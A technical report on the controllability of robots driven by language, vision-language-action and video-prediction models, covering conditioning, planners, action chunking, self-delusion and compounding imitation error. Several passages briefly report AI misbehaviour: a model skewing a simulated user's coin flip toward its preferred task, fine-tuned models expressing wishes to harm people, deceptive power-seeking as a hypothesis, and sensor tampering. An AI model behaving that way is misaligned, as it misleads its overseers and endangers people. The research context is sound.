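# Controllability of language models that sense and act through robots

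## From predicting text to acting in the world

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece. A chatbot produces its reply by drawing one piece after another from those probabilities. In the early 2020s, engineers began connecting these models, and related models that also process images, to robots. Cameras and microphones supply the input, and the output ultimately moves an arm, gripper, wheels or legs. Such a robot is controllable to the extent that people can specify what it should do, steer how it behaves, and stop it.

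*Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a research overview from Meta, defines an embodied AI system as one with a visual, virtual or physical form that lets it interact with its users and surroundings. This definition includes animated avatars and smart glasses but excludes a drone that a person flies by remote control. For robots, the physical case, the overview lists cameras, touch sensors, force and torque sensors, microphones, and inertial units, which measure the robot's own motion.

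After breakfast, someone tells a household robot to clear the kitchen table, then goes to look for a school bag. The robot has wheels, two arms and a camera in its head. The table holds four plates (one with half a slice of toast), a mug of coffee that may still be hot, a bread knife, and a packet of tablets that the cereal box hides from the camera. A toddler is walking round the table. An adult does this job in three minutes, and most of what the adult takes into account, such as whether anyone is still eating, is not in the instruction.

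### Prediction, conditioning and the "camera"

A predictive model gives the probability of the next piece of data, whether text, image or action, from what came before. Nothing in the mathematics is particular to language. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model so that it gives a high probability to the piece that actually came next in the recorded data.

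Researchers disagree about what a model has to learn to predict text well. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list nine possibilities, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent that seeks power, and work out the consequences of the possibility that the model predicts the world. They argue that people write in response to their surroundings, so a model that understood writers' habits but not the world they write in would predict their words badly.

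They call the link between the world and the model a "camera", meaning any operation that turns the world into data. A language model's camera is the whole process in which people write about some events on the internet, developers scrape and filter the pages, and software cuts the remaining text into tokens, the short pieces of text that the model handles. A multimodal model, which takes images or video as well as text, has "wider and broader" cameras. A plainer name for the camera is the observation channel, the route by which facts about the world reach the model as data. If a fact cannot pass through this channel, nobody can get it out of the model or build it into a prompt.

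A robot has two such channels. It learned from recordings made with one set of sensors, and it now acts on live pictures from another, in a kitchen that was probably in none of the recordings. Hubinger and colleagues observe that text reaches a language model in no strict chronological order, so the model also has to estimate a document's date, which is hidden from it. A robot's camera frames, by contrast, arrive in the order in which things happen.

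Conditioning means steering a predictive model by choosing the input from which it predicts. A prompt is the most common case, though Hubinger and colleagues also count some kinds of further training. They describe the model as inferring which states of the world most likely produced the input, then predicting the next observation from those states. If the input says that somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably already there yesterday. The prediction also depends on what else the model has learned. If a prompt says that Hubinger is moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might predict that he is going home to his family, while a model whose data showed that he grew up in the Bay Area might predict an earthquake. The person writing a prompt therefore has only a rough idea of what the model will infer from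 it.

Hubinger and colleagues posted a version of their paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, where one reader doubted this picture and thought it an extremely strong claim. An author replied that they did not expect real models to contain any such machinery, and that the picture was an aid to thinking.

One limit applies however good the model is: people can condition it on what a sensor shows, and not on what is true. The example in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is a diamond in a vault. "The camera shows a diamond" can go into the input, and "the diamond is there" cannot. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. In the kitchen, the camera shows an empty chair and a plate with toast on it. That fits a person who has finished breakfast, and it fits a person who has gone to fetch the jam. (Tampering with a sensor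 exploits the same gap.)

### A simulator does not act

*Simulators* (janus, 2022) gives the best-known account of what a pure predictor is. It compares a model like GPT to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people but don't share the people's plans. Likewise, the model, which janus calls the simulator, can continue a weather report or a story about a smuggler without sharing the smuggler's plans. The characters in the text, called "simulacra", change from scene to scene.

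This argument rests on how pre-training works. In this long first stage, a model learns to predict text that has already been recorded, so its predictions don't change which token comes next. Nobody carries out the predictions or scores their consequences, so janus argues that there is no reason to expect the model to form preferences about those consequences. People introduce feedback later, when they sample a token from the model's prediction, add it to the prompt and run the model again.

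Today's chatbots go through much more training than that. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) think that much of the picture still holds. They propose that pre-training produces a model that can simulate many characters, and that post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust the model on conversations, refines one of these characters, the Assistant. They are unsure how much this leaves out, and some of their own evidence is hard to reconcile with the purest version of the account, in which the model would simulate users neutrally. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from their company, Anthropic, a text in which a *user* flips a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. In one version of the text, the model continued the user's line with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the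 other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants, the same model before post-training typically produced the two outcomes about equally often.

Marks and colleagues also argue that one reason to expect character-like behaviour from a chatbot is that its post-training consists of conversation, and not of strange outputs that "decode into motions of robotic arms and pistons". Training a model to drive a robot consists of more or less that kind of output. One reason for accepting the simulator account, which is already uncertain for chatbots, therefore doesn't apply to robots, whether or not acting gives a predictor aims of its own.

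### What effectors add

An effector is any device through which a model changes the physical world. The standard mathematics for a machine with effectors and imperfect sensors is much older than language models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set it out for a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots when it turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. Their partially observable Markov decision process has these parts:

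- a set of states *s*, each a complete situation: where every plate, person and robot joint is, and how hot the coffee is;
- a set of actions *a*, such as closing the gripper;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a set of observations *o*, and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing *o* once action *a* has led to *s′*;
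- a reward R(s, a), a number that scores taking action *a* in state *s*.

The robot never has *s* to work with, only *o*. What it can do is keep a belief *b*, a probability for each state, and revise it after every action and observation:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s)

The sum gives the chance that the robot landed in *s′*, and the factor in front scales this by how well *s′* fits the sensor reading that followed. Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot starts with equal chances of being in any of those three and tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If it does not see the goal, the chances become 10, 45 and 45% for squares one, two and four. After a second attempt to move east, again without seeing the goal, they are 10, 16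 and 74%, so the robot is probably in square four. In this framework every action can both change the world and yield information, and getting that information can cause damage, as when a robot drives forward and discovers a dead end by crashing into it.

Text is a very simple case of the scheme. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the next token, and the transition as adding that token to the end. This transition never fails, and the state includes every earlier token. But when the kitchen robot closes its gripper on the mug, the mug may slip, and the slip enters the model's input only if a sensor registers it.

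A system runs open loop when it issues outputs without regard to their effects. In a closed loop, the outputs change the world, and the changed world becomes the next input. A model in pre-training runs open loop. A chatbot's loop runs through its own text and a person's replies, and it can wait for those replies. A robot's loop runs through its physical surroundings, which can keep changing while the model computes. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that π₀, a robot model with 3 billion parameters, is meant to supply a command every 20 milliseconds but spends 46 milliseconds just processing its input on a fast desktop graphics card. It also reports that OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, needed at least 321 milliseconds even in a version its engineers had tuned for speed, which is long enough for sixteen commands at π₀'s rate.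 The usual remedy is to produce a batch of commands from a single observation, which makes movement more consistent but leaves the robot running open loop until the batch ends.

### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the rule that turns observations and instructions into actions. In the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) write it as π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l), the probability of action aₜ at time t given all sensor observations so far and the instruction l. In the robots this report covers, the policy is often a vision-language-action model, a single network that takes images and an instruction and outputs motor commands.

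Most of these models learn by behaviour cloning. People guide robots through a great many jobs, often by remote control, while a computer records what the sensors showed and what the person did. Training then minimises the loss

L = −E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, l) ]

where E is the average over the recorded demonstrations. The loss is low when the policy gives a high probability to what the demonstrator did. This looks like next-token prediction with motor commands in place of words, and Rohatgi and colleagues put the relation the other way round: next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning. Either way, a robot policy of this sort is still a predictive model. At the kitchen table it puts out what a demonstrator would probably have done in front of a similar picture. If no demonstrator ever worked with a toddler at their elbow, the recordings offer little guidance.

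Reinforcement learning trains a policy with rewards instead of demonstrations. The policy tries actions and receives a reward rₜ at each step t, and training raises the expected sum E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives earlier rewards more weight. Kaelbling and colleagues use the same sum for planning, where the machine has the transition function in advance. In reinforcement learning, the machine usually has to learn the effects of its actions by trial. This training grades the consequences of outputs, which janus found missing from pre-training. Developers also use reinforcement learning in post-training for chatbots, but the outputs rewarded there are usually text.

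### Specifying, steering and stopping

Specifying a system's behavior means conveying what it should do and avoid. With a chatbot, this is done in writing. Marks and colleagues describe an early method, from 2021, in which researchers turned a model trained only to predict text into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. This made a helpful reply the most probable continuation. Anthropic now also writes a description of the character it wants, which it calls a constitution, and uses post-training to bring that character out.

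Steering means changing how the system tends to behave. Developers steer chatbots mainly in post-training, by reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and penalizing harmful ones. Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to traits such as flattery, and can strengthen a pattern to bring out the trait. Steering is imprecise. Marks and colleagues describe models that were trained to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code.

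Stopping a chatbot has hardly been a problem. In the usual setup, as janus described it, the model sits behind an interface, computes only when a prompt arrives and typically keeps nothing between calls, so a person can stop it by sending no more prompts. Stopping is harder with language models that run terminal commands or browse the web, because a task may be half done when a person steps in. If a robot is holding a mug of coffee above a toddler, the coffee could still spill after the computation is cut off.

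All three tasks are harder in the kitchen, for four reasons. First, some of the harm a robot can do is permanent, and Li and colleagues point out that no content filter can undo it. Second, the robot works in real time, and *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) describes how a slow model's commands can reach the motors after the scene has changed. Third, the robot's cameras show only part of the kitchen's state and miss, for example, the tablets behind the cereal box. Fourth, the robot's inputs depend on its earlier outputs, since every plate it moves changes the next picture. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this violates the assumption behind most statistical learning that examples arrive independently from one unchanging source.

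## Three ways to connect a predictive model to a robot

A language model can choose from a list of skills that a robot already has. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can output the movements directly. Or a video model can predict what the camera would show if the robot did the task, and a second model can work out which movements would produce that video. The choice of design affects how much a person can read before the robot moves, and how long the robot keeps moving before it takes in a new camera image. Some of the most capable robots combine two of these designs.

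### A planner that calls skills

A language model on its own makes a poor planner for a robot, because it can suggest actions that are reasonable as text but that the robot may not be able to carry out. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who has spilled a drink and asks for help. The model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, whether or not there is one in the room. If someone asks how a robot would bring an apple, the model may answer that the robot could go to a shop and buy one.

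Their system, SayCan, doesn't let the model write freely. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short label such as "find a sponge", and the language model only gives each label a probability of being the next line of the plan. SayCan then runs the skill k with the highest score:

score(k) = p(label of k | instruction, steps so far) × p(k succeeds | current state, label of k)

The language model supplies the probability on the left, which measures how useful the skill would be. A separate network uses the camera image to estimate the chance of success on the right. Ahn and colleagues trained this network by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward it learns to predict is the probability of success.

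Suppose someone tells the kitchen robot to clear the table. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Skill | Useful next step | Chance of success here | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the mug | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| pick up a plate | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| pick up the bread knife | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 |
| go to the sink | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model gives the mug the highest score, but the mug is awkward to reach, so the robot picks up a plate. The software then adds "pick up a plate" to the text of the plan and scores every skill again, repeating this process until "done" scores highest.

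One of the plates still has toast on it, and nothing in the formula protects the toast. Only the network that predicts success receives the picture, and it has learned only to predict whether a grasp will work. The language model's training text included a lot about breakfast, but here the model receives only the instruction and the list of steps. The formula also assumes that a failed skill makes no progress and has no other effect, so failing to reach a mug counts the same as dropping it on the toddler.

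Even so, the success estimates nearly doubled performance compared with versions that lacked them. Ahn and colleagues drew up a list of 551 skills involving 17 objects, used the more dependable ones, and tested the robot on 101 tasks in a real kitchen. Performance also improved when they switched to a better language model and changed nothing else. The plan is in English, with a score beside each alternative, so a person can see what the robot is about to do and which other actions it nearly chose.

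In today's version of this design, the planner gets pictures too. Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2026, is an embodied reasoning model, meaning a vision-language model that plans and supervises a robot's task and hands the movement to another model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. It takes in text, images, video and sound, and puts out only text. Google's *Robotics with streaming*, a guide for developers, explains how that text ends up moving a robot:

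1. The developer lists what the robot can do as functions, each with a name, a description and the values it needs. One function might drive the robot to a named place. Another might pass an instruction in words to a VLA.
2. The developer's program sends the model sound, text and camera images, with at most one image a second.
3. The model chooses a function and sends a message with its name and values.
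4. The developer's program receives the message, runs the function on the robot and sends back the result. The model then chooses the next step.

Images alone don't trigger a response from the model, so Google recommends that the program send a "heartbeat" once a second. Each heartbeat contains the latest image and a short text telling the model to inspect the scene and decide whether to let the current step continue, start the next one or finish. The heartbeats can keep going while the robot moves, so the model can follow a grasp or a pour as it happens.

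*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) shows the system running Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, which fetches a popcorn snack on request. Hansen and Xu also measured how well the model follows events on video. It sorted frames into five levels of progress, from just begun to nearly complete, with 57.4% accuracy. It did better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error is small enough for deciding when to start on the next plate, but marginal for pouring coffee, since a cup can overflow in a second.

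ER 2 receives the picture, so the toast can now affect the plan. SayCan estimated a step's chance of success separately, but here a single model judges both whether the step is useful and whether it will work. The interface in Google's guide doesn't report either judgement as a number.

Every function call passes through the developer's own program, so that is the easiest place to veto a step. The program can refuse a call, record it, or hold it until a person approves. The model also depends on the program to report what happened. In Google's sample code, developers are meant to replace a placeholder that reports success after every call. If the replacement is no more informative, the model can detect that the mug is on the floor only from the camera images.

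### A model that outputs the movements

A VLA needs no list of skills. *π0* (2024), which describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, writes what the model learns as a conditional distribution:

p(Aₜ | oₜ), where Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁]

The observation oₜ contains the current camera images, the instruction and readings from the robot's joints. Each action *a* is a list of numbers, such as how far to move the hand in each direction and how far to close the gripper. Lower-level controllers turn these numbers into motor currents. Roboticists call a sequence of H actions an action chunk. If H is 1, the model predicts one action at a time.

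RT-2, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Google DeepMind, treats actions as a kind of text. *RT-2* (2023) describes how the software divides the range of each number in an action into 256 equal bins and gives each bin a token. If the hand can move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, each bin covers about 0.8 millimetres. An action takes eight numbers, seven for the hand and gripper and one that ends the task. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives the example "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", which is one number short. The model predicts these tokens after a picture and an instruction just as it would predict words, except that during a robot task the software lets it choose only from the action tokens.

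The model was slow. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the version with 55 billion parameters produced one to three actions a second, and a version with 5 billion produced about five.

The π models generate a whole chunk at once, as continuous numbers, by a method called flow matching. In training, the software takes a chunk A from a human demonstration and a chunk of random noise ε, and mixes them in some proportion τ between 0 and 1. *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation* (2026) writes out the mixture and the loss, here with τ for the proportion:

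A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

L = E ‖ v(A^τ, o, τ) − (A − ε) ‖²

The network v receives the mixture, the observation and τ, and learns to output A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot has to act, the software starts from fresh noise and follows the network's directions in a few small steps. Suppose a chunk contains one number, the demonstrator moved the hand by 3 centimetres, and the noise is −1. The direction is then 3 − (−1) = 4, and four steps, each a quarter of that distance, take the number from −1 to 0, 1, 2 and 3. The 552-billion-parameter VLA in *ScaleVLA* (2026) also uses four steps.

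A simpler network could output the demonstrated movement directly, but it would do badly where people do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators reached round the mug on the left and half on the right, a network that minimises squared error would learn the average path, which goes through the mug. Flow matching can keep both routes, and the noise determines which one the robot takes. The same picture and instruction can therefore lead to different movements on different runs, so passing a test once shows only one of the things the robot might do in that situation.

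#### How long a robot moves on one observation

A chunk of n commands sent at f commands per second lasts n/f seconds. A π0 chunk has 50 actions, so at 50 commands per second a full chunk lasts 1 second, and the last command starts 0.98 seconds after the first. Including the model's processing time, that last command is based on an image more than a second old, which is enough time for a toddler to take a couple of steps.

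Developers can shorten the gap by discarding part of each chunk. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) has π0.5, a later model from Physical Intelligence, predict ten commands and replan after five. On one simulated benchmark, ScaleVLA predicts 16 commands and replans after eight, which would last 0.4 seconds at 20 commands a second. On another benchmark, it predicts 30 commands and computes a replacement chunk while the robot carries out the old one. This avoids pauses, but the new chunk is based on a picture that is already somewhat out of date when the chunk takes over.

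#### Reading and redirecting a VLA

A person can't do much with fifty rows of joint positions, but software can check each command against a speed limit or the position of an obstacle just before it reaches the motors. This run-time filter will catch an arm swinging towards a toddler, but not an arm moving smoothly to take away someone's toast, because that movement is slow enough and hits nothing.

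Some VLAs generate a line of text between receiving an instruction and moving. *RoboQuest* (2026) trains π0.5 to predict the current subtask in words as well as a chunk of 20 actions, which lasts one second in its simulator. The part of the model that generates the actions takes the subtask as an input, so the words influence the movement. Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, also produces text before it acts. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it can use this stage to break a long task into shorter segments that the robot can manage. A person who reads "pick up the mug" at this point can object to it, but the text doesn't specify whether the robot will lift the mug carefully or spill the coffee.

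People can also interrupt a robot in ordinary language. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes robots that explain their approach as they work and that users can redirect without using technical terms.

#### What current VLAs can do

Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer movements learned on one robot to another with a different body, but it handled unfamiliar instructions better than it generalised its actions. Google DeepMind's web page *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports progress scores of 0.83 on tasks like those in the model's training, 0.76 when the instructions were unfamiliar, and 0.54 on tests of how well its actions generalised.

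Gemini Robotics 2 followed in July 2026. Earlier Gemini Robotics models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the new model controlling all of Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. When told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps and puts it in the bin. The model also ties knots and seals plastic bags, using a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 independent ways. When paired with ER 2, it can work through tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. A smaller version runs on the robot itself, without a network connection, and typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed body.

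Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026, after testing it on more than 200 real tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported some of the results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The success rate rose from 0% with the earlier baseline to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

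The model was also tried on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. An ER model kept track of the workflow while 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts that covers. If the figure applies to each object and failures are independent, a robot that did equally well in the kitchen would clear all eight things there (four plates, the mug, the knife, the tablets and the cereal box) without a failure about 72% of the time (0.96⁸).

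### Predicting a video and acting it out

UniPi, a system from 2023, gets its actions from a model that predicts video. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (2023) introduced it, and its control loop has four steps:

1. The video model receives the current camera image and an instruction, and generates the frames that would follow if the robot carried out the instruction.
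2. An inverse dynamics model compares each pair of neighbouring frames and estimates the action that would lead from one to the other.
3. The robot carries out those actions.
4. The video model generates a new video from the situation the robot has reached.

The video comes from p(frames | current image, instruction), and each action comes from q(action | current image, next predicted image). UniPi completed about 52%, 76% and 46% of the instructions in three groups of tasks that were new to it.

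Splitting the work this way makes training data easier to find. As *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) points out, the video model can learn from large collections of ordinary video, which contain no record of motor commands, and only the inverse dynamics model needs recordings from robots. The inverse dynamics model may not need many recordings. *VeriTouch* (2026) trains one on 355 real and 540 simulated recordings of eight tasks. This model processes video in overlapping clips of 17 frames. Where clips overlap, it gives more weight to the estimate nearer a clip's centre, where it can use frames on both sides.

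This is the most literal case of acting by conditioning a predictor, as Hubinger and colleagues use the term. The input amounts to "here is the kitchen now, and this is a video of a robot clearing the table", and the model predicts how the video continues. The robot then performs the movements it makes in the predicted video.

But the model predicts the whole scene, not just the arm. If people mostly kept out of the way in the training videos, the model may draw the toddler stepping back from the table. The inverse dynamics model extracts the arm's movements from that video and the arm follows them, but nothing makes the real toddler step back. The model may also draw an empty mug when the real one is full.

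A person can also give these models a more exact instruction than a sentence. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026), the input includes the motion that an object should make, such as the path of a mug. The video model generates video of a robot producing that motion, and an inverse dynamics model converts the video into commands. Specifying the mug's path leaves less open to interpretation than "clear the table", but somebody has to work out the path.

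#### World-action models

UniPi's two models learn separately. Many newer systems train one model to predict future images and actions together:

p(future images, actions | current image, instruction)

World-action models are systems that tie the two kinds of prediction together, though many researchers also use the name for two-part systems like UniPi. *Motus* (2025), a joint model, can generate video and actions together, predict the video that would result from given actions, recover the actions from a video, or output actions alone, as a VLA does.

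Developers have a strong reason to skip the video, because *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) traces the delay in these systems to imagining before acting, not to model size. When Motus skipped the video, it performed competitively with its joint mode on a randomised simulated benchmark. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) describes two systems, Fast-WAM and GigaWorld-Policy, that learn from images and actions together but can produce actions directly when the robot is running. In *Hydra-0* (2026), the video model still computes an internal representation of the future, and the system reads the actions off that representation without turning it into pictures.

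The predicted video is the part of the design that a supervisor can readily understand, but it is also the slow part, and developers are removing it. Without it, the supervisor gets only a list of numbers, as with any other VLA, instead of a short video of what the robot is predicted to do in the next few seconds.

Even when there is a film, it can mislead. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* reports that physical understanding is poor across the leading video generators, and that those with realistic pictures are no better at physics than the rest. A film may show a clean lift that would fail with a real mug. The inverse dynamics model adds more errors. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that when such models label recordings with actions, their errors build up at the edges of the training data, where world models most need reliable labels. A scene with a toddler at the robot's elbow is likely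 to be near such an edge. The arm may therefore move differently from the film that someone approved.

### Comparing the designs

All of these systems end with a probability for an action *a*, given an observation *o* and an instruction *l*. Some of them pass through an intermediate step *z* that a person can read, such as the name of a skill or a predicted video:

p(a | o, l) = Σ_z p(z | o, l) · p(a | z, o, l)

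Vetoing *z* rules out one way of continuing, but after *z* is approved, the robot can still make any movement to which p(a | z, o, l) assigns nonzero probability. "Pick up the mug" allows a wide range of speeds, grips and paths. A video narrows that range considerably if the robot follows it.

| Design | What a person can read before the robot moves | How often it takes in a new observation | Where a person or program can intervene |
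|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | The next skill, with scores for the alternatives | Once per skill | Between skills, or by removing a skill from the list |
| ER 2 calling a VLA | The function call, including any instruction to the VLA | Up to one image a second for ER 2; once per chunk for a typical VLA | In the developer's program before each call, and at the VLA's commands |
| RT-2 | Eight numbers for one action | About one to five times a second | At each command, by a filter |
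| π0 and π0.5 | A chunk of numbers; in some versions, a subtask in words | Once per chunk or part of a chunk, from a fraction of a second to about a second | At the subtask, where there is one, and at each command |
| UniPi | A video of the predicted movement | Once per generated video | Before the robot acts on the video, and at each command |
| World-action model that skips the video | A chunk of numbers | Once per chunk or part of a chunk | At each command, by a filter |

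## When the model's own actions become its evidence

A robot policy learns from recordings in which a person chose every action. Once it runs on a robot, the policy chooses the actions, and their results come back through the cameras as its next input. A policy that predicts the recordings almost perfectly can still go wrong on the robot, because the same input may no longer mean what it meant in the recordings.

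### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

Someone asks the kitchen robot for a paring knife, which is equally likely to be in the left or the right drawer. In the recordings, the demonstrators usually knew where the knife was and opened the correct drawer 90% of the time. The robot can't see into a closed drawer, so the model gives each drawer a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random, in this case the left.

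If a demonstrator had opened the left drawer, that would be good evidence about the knife. By Bayes' rule,

P(knife left | demonstrator opens left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A model that has learned to predict demonstrators treats its own choice the same way and also arrives at 0.9. But its choice was a coin toss, so the probability should still be 0.5.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this error self-delusion. It arises because the knife's location influences both what the demonstrator does and what turns up in the drawer. The correct calculation treats the robot's action as an intervention, written do(a), meaning that something other than the knife's location determined the action. An intervention leaves the probability where it was:

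P(knife left | do(open left)) = P(knife left) = 0.5

The model can still learn from what the camera shows after the action. Suppose tea towels hide a knife from the camera 20% of the time, and the robot opens the left drawer and sees no knife. If the model conditions on its own action, the probability that the knife is in the left drawer is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1), or about 0.64, so the robot keeps searching under the towels. If the model treats the action as an intervention, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.17, and the robot should try the other drawer.

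The error can compound over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew the best arm and pulled it 60% of the time. An imitator without this knowledge then played six games of twenty rounds. In three games it conditioned on its own pulls, and it settled on a bad arm in two of them. In one of those two, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and won five times. In the other three games it treated its pulls as interventions. It tried more arms early on and chose the best arm in at least eight of the last ten rounds.

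The delusion matters little if the observations show what the expert knew, as they would if the drawers had glass fronts. The delusion can also occur in a model without memory. Its current image shows an arm in the left drawer, and in the recordings someone usually picked up a knife right after that.

### What the remedy requires of training

A bigger model, or more recordings of the same kind, won't help. The recordings really do show that people who open the left drawer tend to find a knife there. Ortega and colleagues propose a different way of training:

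1. The expert learns the hidden fact, such as where the knife is, and the model doesn't.
2. The model gives a probability for each possible action, then takes one.
3. The expert names the action they would have taken at that point, and training raises the probability the model gave to it.
4. The run continues from the model's own action.

In these runs, the model's actions aren't based on knowledge of the hidden facts, so training teaches it not to treat them as evidence. But this requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and can comment on the model's runs. Recordings can't replace the expert. If the model opens the left drawer and the demonstrator in the recording opened the right one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording that begins with the left drawer doesn't solve the problem, because it probably comes from a kitchen where the knife was on the left,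 and even a collection with every possible sequence of events would have this flaw.

Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Researchers have since made progress under added assumptions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), for example, covers cases where hidden facts change during a task and the expert knows them only in part.

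Another approach is to train the model on what happened when it acted. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tried this with a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and five had random settings that only the experts knew. After a small model trained on the experts' games had flipped the last few switches, it predicted that the lock would open, whichever way it had flipped them. Douglas and colleagues then trained it on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. The gap between its predictions and the true chance of success, measured as a divergence between probabilities, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy at finding the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, since it still had no way of knowing the last five settings. The labels are essential because, as Ortega and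 colleagues warn, retraining will confirm a model's delusions if its own text simply joins its training data.

### How small errors grow

A policy can go wrong even when its cameras show everything the demonstrator saw. Suppose it has an average probability ε of making a mistake at each step in situations the demonstrators encountered. After one mistake, the robot may be holding a plate at a tilt that appears in no recording, which makes its next action more likely to be wrong too.

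Ross and colleagues give a bound on the damage, which they credit to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. If a task has T steps and each step costs at most 1, then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

The chance that the policy leaves the demonstrator's path is at most Tε. In the worst case it leaves at the first step and gets all T steps wrong, so the expected number of errors is T × Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is a 10% chance of 100 errors, or 10 expected errors. If the first mistake is equally likely at every step, the expected number is about 5. On recordings, where each step starts from the demonstrator's situation even after a mistake, the same policy would make only Tε = 0.1 expected errors.

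Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot runs its current policy, and an expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. Developers add these examples to the training data, train a new policy and repeat the process. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the same numbers give 0.1 expected errors.

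This looks a hundred times better, but ε now means the error rate in situations that the policy itself gets into, which may be harder to keep low. The bound also depends on mistakes being reversible. An expert can level a tilted plate, but if one mistake can ruin the whole task, such as breaking the plate, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

DAgger resembles the training method used to correct self-delusion, since in both an expert gives feedback on the model's own runs. Ortega and colleagues point out that a model that could predict the expert perfectly would gain nothing from DAgger. But when the expert knows something the model can't observe, the model needs the feedback however good it is.

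#### Why movement is harder than text

A model can match a demonstrator's token exactly, but the hand position it chooses for a robot will almost always be slightly off. Earlier theory found that when actions are discrete, the error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that it can grow exponentially when actions are continuous. For example, a deviation of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 5% per step reaches about 13 millimetres after 100 steps, enough to miss the handle of a mug.

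Their main theorem says that such tasks exist, not that every task is like this. It has several conditions:

- The learner has only recordings, with no practice and no expert to consult, and doesn't know in advance how the machine responds to commands.
- The demonstrator's actions are deterministic and vary smoothly with the situation.
- The imitator is also smooth and has no memory. It may add random noise, but the noise can't depend on the situation.
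- The machine is stable, meaning that the effects of a small disturbance die away exponentially fast, both with the demonstrator in control and with no control at all.

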